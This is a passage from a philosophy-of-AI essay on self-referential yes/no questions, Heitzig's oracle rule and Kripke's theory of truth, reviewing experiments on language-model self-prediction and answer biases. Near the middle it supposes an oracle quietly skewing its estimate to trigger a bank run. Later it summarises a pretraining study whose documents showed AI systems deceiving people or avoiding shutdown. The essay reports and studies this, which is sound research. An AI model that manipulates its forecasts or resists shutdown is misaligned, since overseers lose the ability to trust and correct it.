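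The even-handed variant also has a partial parallel in Kripke's theory. Fitting proves that if the rule preserves every verdict we start with, there is a smallest fixed point containing those verdicts. Heitzig likewise starts from a set that his rule preserves. He can include all the self-consistent reports, because probabilities such as 10% and 90% can belong to the same set. But Kripke can't start with both "τ is true" and "τ is false", because those verdicts conflict. The nearest equivalent in his theory, the largest intrinsic fixed point, gives τ no truth value.

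### Whether the rule leaves any choice

Heitzig claims that his rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, which is true in a narrow sense. The rule allows only one answer once we know how people would react to each possible report and have settled the baseline, the variant and the kinds of sets the oracle may report. The designers can settle those last three before they know what anyone will ask, which makes it hard to aim the rule at a particular bank or start-up. This is an advantage over an oracle that chooses case by case.

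However, somebody still has to make those decisions, and they can affect what happens. The sets that the oracle may report form what mathematicians call a lattice. Suppose that the baseline chance of a bank run is 61%. If the oracle may report any interval, it reports 61% to 90%, which is a serious warning. If the designers want simpler reports, they might allow only intervals that begin and end at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The oracle then has to round 61% outwards to the interval from 50% to 75%. Because this interval extends below the 60% threshold, the range spreads in both directions until the oracle reports 0% to 100%, which is no longer a warning.

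The choice of variant matters just as much. In Heitzig's example, the start-up has a 22% chance of success if the oracle reports the least answer and a 41% chance if it reports the even-handed one. Heitzig acknowledges that choosing between them is a real modelling decision. He defends both because a rule fixes each in advance, but that is not a reason to use one over the other, and the founder and her competitors would probably disagree about which to use.

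*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) makes a similar point about single predictions. In the setting it studies, aiming only for accuracy is not neutral and can harm the people whose behaviour the system predicts. Choosing a model by the consequences of its predictions involves moral values, but preferring stable and accurate predictions may too. I think Heitzig's rule can't be neutral in its effects either, even if nobody picked it to favour one outcome, because the oracle has to follow some rule and different rules lead to different outcomes.

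The oracle can also regain some influence through its estimates of f, which it has to make for every set it might announce. Heitzig proposes grading these estimates only for accuracy, and he lists the problem of estimating reactions to unannounced reports as an open question. A small error can change the report a lot. If the oracle estimates the baseline chance of a bank run at 59%, it reports 10% to 59%, but at 61% it reports 61% to 90%. An oracle that wanted a bank run would need to shift its estimate by only two points, and nobody could compare the estimate with what would have happened if it had said nothing.

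Developers could test the estimated baseline by making the oracle sometimes decline to answer, at random, and recording how often the event occurs. This would help with banks and start-ups but not with the yes-question. We already know that a system that declines has said neither "yes" nor "no", and we can't learn from any number of trials which of the two to count it as.

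## Whether the comparison explains what a real system's answer rests on

Heitzig's rule answers the yes-question only after somebody has decided what staying silent counts as. An ordinary chatbot answers it without that decision, because its weights, prompt and method of picking words together always produce a reply. Does the comparison with the truth-teller tell us anything about why the chatbot gives the reply it does?

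### Whether the question or the system leaves the answer open

For each word of its reply, a language model calculates how probable every possible next word is. The surrounding software then picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to those probabilities. Together, the weights, the prompt and the random numbers determine the reply. Someone could therefore argue that nothing about the reply is indeterminate, and that τ is a poor model for it.

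Researchers can sometimes trace the cause of an answer in detail. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for a number between 1 and 30. It answered 17. When they increased the activity of a single neuron just before the answer, it answered 15. The model wrote the digit 1 first in both cases, and the edit had ended by then, but it still changed the second digit. With the range 1 to 40, switching the same neuron off raised the share of 17s from 2% to 77% on wordings they had not used to find it. None of a hundred random neurons with a similar weight raised the probability of 17 by more than 0.3 percentage points.

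A system's answer can also depend on things outside the conversation. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave logic puzzles to four open models, with the software always picking the most probable word. When Bae reran some of the prompts one at a time instead of in batches, only 175 of 256 final answers stayed the same. The answers had apparently depended on which other prompts the computer was processing at the same time.

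But a cause of an answer need not be a reason for it. If we edited a neuron so that a model gave 54 for seven times eight, we would turn a right answer into a wrong one. When Huang and Liu changed the answer from 17 to 15, the new answer was just as good, because both numbers lie between 1 and 30. For the yes-question, no edit can make the system wrong as long as it still says "yes" or "no". We could know everything about the neuron responsible and still have no reason why the system should have said "yes".

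A better objection is that the yes-question is about the system, so the system's weights are among the facts it concerns. An engineer with the weights and the random numbers could work out that the reply will be "yes", so for her the question would be as settled as any other about a program. I think this is right about the engineer, provided she keeps her prediction to herself. But the system can't do the same, because its calculation would have to include itself, like the program that runs a copy of itself. Language models don't attempt this calculation. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that a model can't run itself on a prompt before it answers, so it has to estimate what it would say.

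Groundedness concerns what the content of a question settles, and Kripke's theory was not meant to explain what causes anyone to say a word. The point about causes therefore doesn't refute the comparison, but the comparison's lesson is mostly negative. It shows that we shouldn't look to the question to explain why a system answers "yes" to the yes-question, but it doesn't show where we should look.

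### A sentence can wait, but a program has to stop

τ can go without a truth value forever, because nobody has to assign it one. A chatbot limited to "yes" and "no" has to produce a word. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, puts its input through 80 layers of calculation and then has its probabilities for the next word, whether or not the question has a settled answer. Nothing in it corresponds to the endless series of stages at which τ still has no value.

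Theories of truth list the consistent answers, but they may also explain why a system gives one of them, because each theory comes with a procedure that a system could follow. These procedures lead to different predictions, which we can test. A system that followed Kripke's construction would decline to answer the yes-question if it could, one that revised its drafts would keep whatever it had drafted, and one that treated unsupported claims as false would say "no".

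Bae's experiment comes closest to such a test. Its puzzles consist of four to six statements about one another's truth, and the model must classify one of them as true, false, underdetermined or inconsistent. A smaller example shows the idea:

- A: B is true.
- B: C is false.
- C: A is false and B is true.

The only consistent solution is that A and B are true and C is false. Kripke's stages never assign these values, because each statement can get a value only after another does. Bae used 56 circular puzzles that each had exactly one solution, and paired each with a grounded version that replaced enough of the references with "true" or "false" to break the circle without changing the solution.

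The models classified 72% of the grounded twins correctly but only 32% of the circular puzzles. They called the circular puzzles inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the twins, and this verdict was always wrong. Groundedness therefore seems to affect how models answer, though not in the way it should under any of the theories. On Kripke's account, the statements would have no value in the smallest fixed point, which is different from being contradictory. Bae attributes the errors to models treating circular talk about truth as a sign of contradiction when they can't settle it. This habit gives the right verdict on the liar but the wrong one on any circular puzzle that has a solution. Restating the puzzles as conditions on bits, with no mention of truth, reduced the "inconsistent" verdicts by 36 points, but the models then got only 18% of the puzzles right.

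Bae also compared Kripke's procedure with one that resembles the revision theory. In 15 of the 56 circular puzzles, repeated revision leads to the same solution from every starting guess. A model that worked by revision should find these 15 about as easy as the grounded twins. Gemma 2 9B called 57% of the 15 inconsistent, compared with 63% of the other circular puzzles and 4% of the grounded twins. Two of the other three models showed a similar pattern, and Llama 3.2 11B called many of the grounded twins inconsistent too. This favours Kripke's notion over revision, but only weakly, since Bae added the comparison after seeing the main results. The models may also have been reacting to something simpler, such as a visible loop in the text. Bae says that the mathematics describes the task and not how a model computes.

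A smaller set of Bae's items included truth-tellers and liars in ordinary English. Qwen3-VL-8B correctly labelled every truth-teller underdetermined and every liar inconsistent. However, the prompt had already defined these labels, and classifying τ is easier than answering a question when the answer can make itself true, which the model never had to do in this experiment.

Models can also answer such a sentence consistently and still disagree with each other. *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026) had five models score "This sentence is false" five times each for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Every time, Claude gave 0.5, 1 and 0.5; DeepSeek gave 0.5 for all three; and Llama gave 0, 1 and 0. Since they all scored the same sentence, a theory of the liar can't explain the difference without adding something about the models.

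Nobody seems to have published an experiment that asks a language model the yes-question itself. The available evidence comes from two kinds of experiment, each of which shares one feature with that question. In the first, models predict their own behavior, but there is a fact to get right. The second lets models choose freely between correct answers, though the answers aren't about the models.

### Predicting a reply to a different prompt

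In the best-known experiment of the first kind, Binder and colleagues found that Llama, after training, predicted itself better than GPT-4o predicted it. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. The advantage therefore can't come simply from one model being more capable.

Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on replies written by Claude, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that a model may simulate the beginning of its reply internally and then identify the property it was asked about. This would explain why their models did badly on properties of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story. On some questions, models also had no advantage in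 predicting their own behaviour. When the task was to predict whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time and Llama 74.5%.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model may predict itself well just because no other model is as similar to it. They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where they could compare a model's answers about a sentence with the probabilities it assigns. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. After they accounted for this similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models', including those of a version of the same model trained from a different random seed.

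These results don't flatly contradict each other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models predict themselves better because the predictor and the model it predicts have the same learned concepts, and that they needn't observe their own processing to do so. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make a related point about Binder's result. A model that simulates its own reply uses information other models lack, but it need not represent any of its internal states *as* its own.

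Later attempts to find the advantage have had mixed results. Naphade and colleagues found one without special training (p = 0.021). *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage when models predicted whether their own answers would be correct. *The Quine Test* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with those of an observer who had the same information, and the two did equally well. Blandfort and Pawar gave an outside model the same record of past behaviour that the target model had, and the outside model's predictions correlated better with the target's behaviour than the target's own predictions did (+0.28 against +0.19).

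Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, asked models whether a change to a prompt would change their answer. In one example, adding a short misleading statement to a school maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers would stay the same. Training improved these predictions, but a trained Qwen model could predict Llama better than Llama predicted itself. A different pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

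Poor self-prediction is not very surprising. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) notes that the usual training methods never reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

Because these predictions can be wrong, we can't learn from the experiments what an answer to the yes-question rests on. A program that only prints "yes" gets the yes-question right every time, so a model wouldn't need privileged knowledge of itself to do the same, even if researchers agreed that models have such knowledge. If a model scored 100% on the yes-question and 49% on Binder's questions, we would be wrong to conclude that it knew its present reply better than its other replies.

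The no-question has a loose counterpart in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), which tests whether models can anticipate what they would say and use this to give a different answer. When models changed their answer, most usually switched to their second choice from an earlier test. This suggests they were moving away from an answer they had anticipated, although some other results would also fit a model that just adds noise to its decision.

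### Choices that nothing settles

In the other kind of experiment, researchers ask models for a random pick, and the models strongly favour certain answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) made each of the following requests to one model 200 times.

| Request | Favourite answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% |
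| A whole number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% |
| A letter of the alphabet | G | 47% |
| A coin flip | heads | 85% |

When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52% of its replies. Models from five other families, given the range from 1 to 100, favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. If something about the request supported 42, we would expect the models to agree more.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, looked for the source of these favourites by calculating the probability of each number directly instead of counting replies. Ansari compared 15 models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All 15 spread their choices less evenly after tuning. When Gemma 3 4B chose from 1 to 30, the share of probability that would have to move between numbers to make the spread even rose from 13.5% to 96.6%. After tuning, once its reply began with "Answer: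 ", it gave 17 with a probability that rounds to 100%.

Instruction tuning doesn't push every model towards the same number. The probability of 17 rose in ten of the pairs and fell in five. The usual method of discarding improbable words before drawing one made little difference, so the favourites come from the models rather than from the random draw. Ansari also ran some of the models on two machines with different hardware and number formats, and their favourite numbers differed in about 4% of the conditions. The study can't show which part of the tuning is responsible. The untuned models also needed a different prompt, with two worked examples, because they don't take instructions in a chat.

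Wording also affects the answer, sometimes in odd ways. *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024) asked models for sequences of coin flips, and over 94% of the sequences began with heads. For Qwen, the share was 47% when the prompt mentioned heads first and 91% when it mentioned tails first. People, by contrast, are more likely to start with heads if they read "heads" first. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 spread its choices almost evenly over the numbers from −10 to 10 when the instructions were in English, but its choices did not vary when they were in Chinese.

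The yes-question mentions "yes" but not "no". A model with a slight tendency to repeat or avoid a word from the prompt could therefore answer it consistently for a reason unrelated to predicting its own answer.

We probably can't find out what a model's answer rests on by asking the model. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) examined models that had to choose between options such as "male" and "female" and said they had chosen at random. Most of them still favoured one of the two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares such behaviour with classic psychological experiments in which people confidently explained their choices with reasons that demonstrably had not caused them.

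A model that says 42 every time it is asked for a random number has failed at the task, but a model that always says "yes" to the yes-question has made no mistake. Huang and Liu's prompt is closer to the yes-question, since it doesn't require a random number and any number between 1 and 30 is a correct answer. Even so, 17 is in that range whatever the model says, whereas "yes" becomes correct only when the model says it.

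Huang and Liu found a neuron through which one can change the model's answer, but they say they have not established why the model preferred 17 to begin with. In two larger models, they found no single neuron that met their criterion. So we have good evidence that training, wording and small internal differences can decide between equally correct answers, but much less evidence about how these factors combine in any particular case.

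### Training on text about AI

A model's training text includes a great deal about AI systems, and this could influence its answer. If the model then behaves the way the text says AI systems behave, the description has helped to make itself true.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one model's documents, the AI systems chose a misaligned action, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown. In the other's, they chose an aligned action. The researchers then described situations to each model and had it choose between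 two actions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned one.

| Text about AI | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The effects changed but persisted after all the models went through the same further training as assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model trained on aligned examples 9%. The model trained on text about misaligned AI now chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text.

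Tice and colleagues call these effects self-fulfilling, but I think the term fits the documents about aligned AI better than those about misaligned AI. We can treat each set as a forecast of what an AI will do. The first forecast nearly came true, since the model that read about aligned AI chose the aligned action 91% of the time in the situations covered. The model that read about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, about the same as choosing at random between the two options. The model's character would have been a slow version of the truth-teller if each description had turned out correct for the model that learned from it, but the results show this for at most one description.

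The study can show that text about AI causes a change in behaviour, which we couldn't learn by examining a finished model. But it measures behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and its models are small by current standards. The error bars cover different versions of the prompt, not repeated training runs. No model was asked to predict the answer it was giving.

A small experiment by Naphade and colleagues suggests that training can shape a prediction along with the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 prompts to begin its replies with randomly assigned words. After training, the model was better at naming the assigned words when asked "What will my first word likely be?", a question not included in the training. If the same thing happens with the yes-question, training that makes a model say "yes" more often would also make it predict that it will say "yes", and its answer would look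 like self-knowledge.

### A test with the question held fixed

A decisive test would compare an open question with a settled one while changing as little else as possible. Bae's twins came close, but their wording differed slightly. A better test would ask a system that has already given twenty answers whether most of its twenty-one answers, including this one, will be "yes".

| Record so far | Correct reply to "Will most of your twenty-one answers be yes?" | Correct reply to "Will most of your twenty-one answers be no?" |
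|---|---|---|
| 12 yes, 8 no | yes | no |
| 10 yes, 10 no | yes or no | neither |
| 8 yes, 12 no | no | yes |

The wording in each column stays the same, so whether the question is settled depends only on the record, as it does with Nixon's and Dean's statements about each other. When the record is even, the first question behaves like the truth-teller and the second like the liar.

Researchers could then vary everything that might cause an answer:

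- They could calculate the exact probability of each reply, as Ansari did, and also sample replies with many random seeds.
- They could use models that differ only in the random seed from which their training started, like some of those in Song and colleagues' study.
- They could change the language, the order in which the prompt mentions "yes" and "no", and the order of the twenty earlier answers.
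- They could train some copies on documents in which other AI systems say "yes" to questions about their own answers, and other copies on documents in which they say "no". Neither set should contain the test question.

If the comparison with the truth-teller is useful, these changes should affect the replies much more when the record is even than when it is twelve to eight. If a model instead says "yes" 95% of the time whatever the record, even when the record settles the question, it has a habit of saying "yes". Both replies would still be correct for an even record, but this would explain nothing about that model.

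The test needs two further controls. A model may be bad at counting, so researchers should show it the same record as belonging to another system and ask which answer is ahead. *I am a Strange Dataset* (2024) uses a similar control, replacing a sentence about itself with a sentence about that sentence. The other control is a free choice with no self-reference, such as "Say yes or no; either will do." If the seeds, wording and training affect this choice exactly as they affect the question with an even record, then the result depends only on two answers being acceptable, not on each answer making itself correct. I suspect this is true of current models, but nobody has checked.

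The same design could show whether any of the theories of truth describes how a model selects its answer. Researchers would let the model decline to answer and, in some trials, give it a draft reply to check. A model that works outwards from the facts should answer when the record is twelve to eight and decline when it is even. A model that treats unsupported claims as false should say "no" to the first question when the record is even, whatever the draft says. A model that revises should correct a wrong draft when the record is twelve to eight but keep either draft when it is even, so whoever wrote the draft would determine the answer. Because a model that tends to agree with people might also keep either draft, some of the drafts should come from the model itself.
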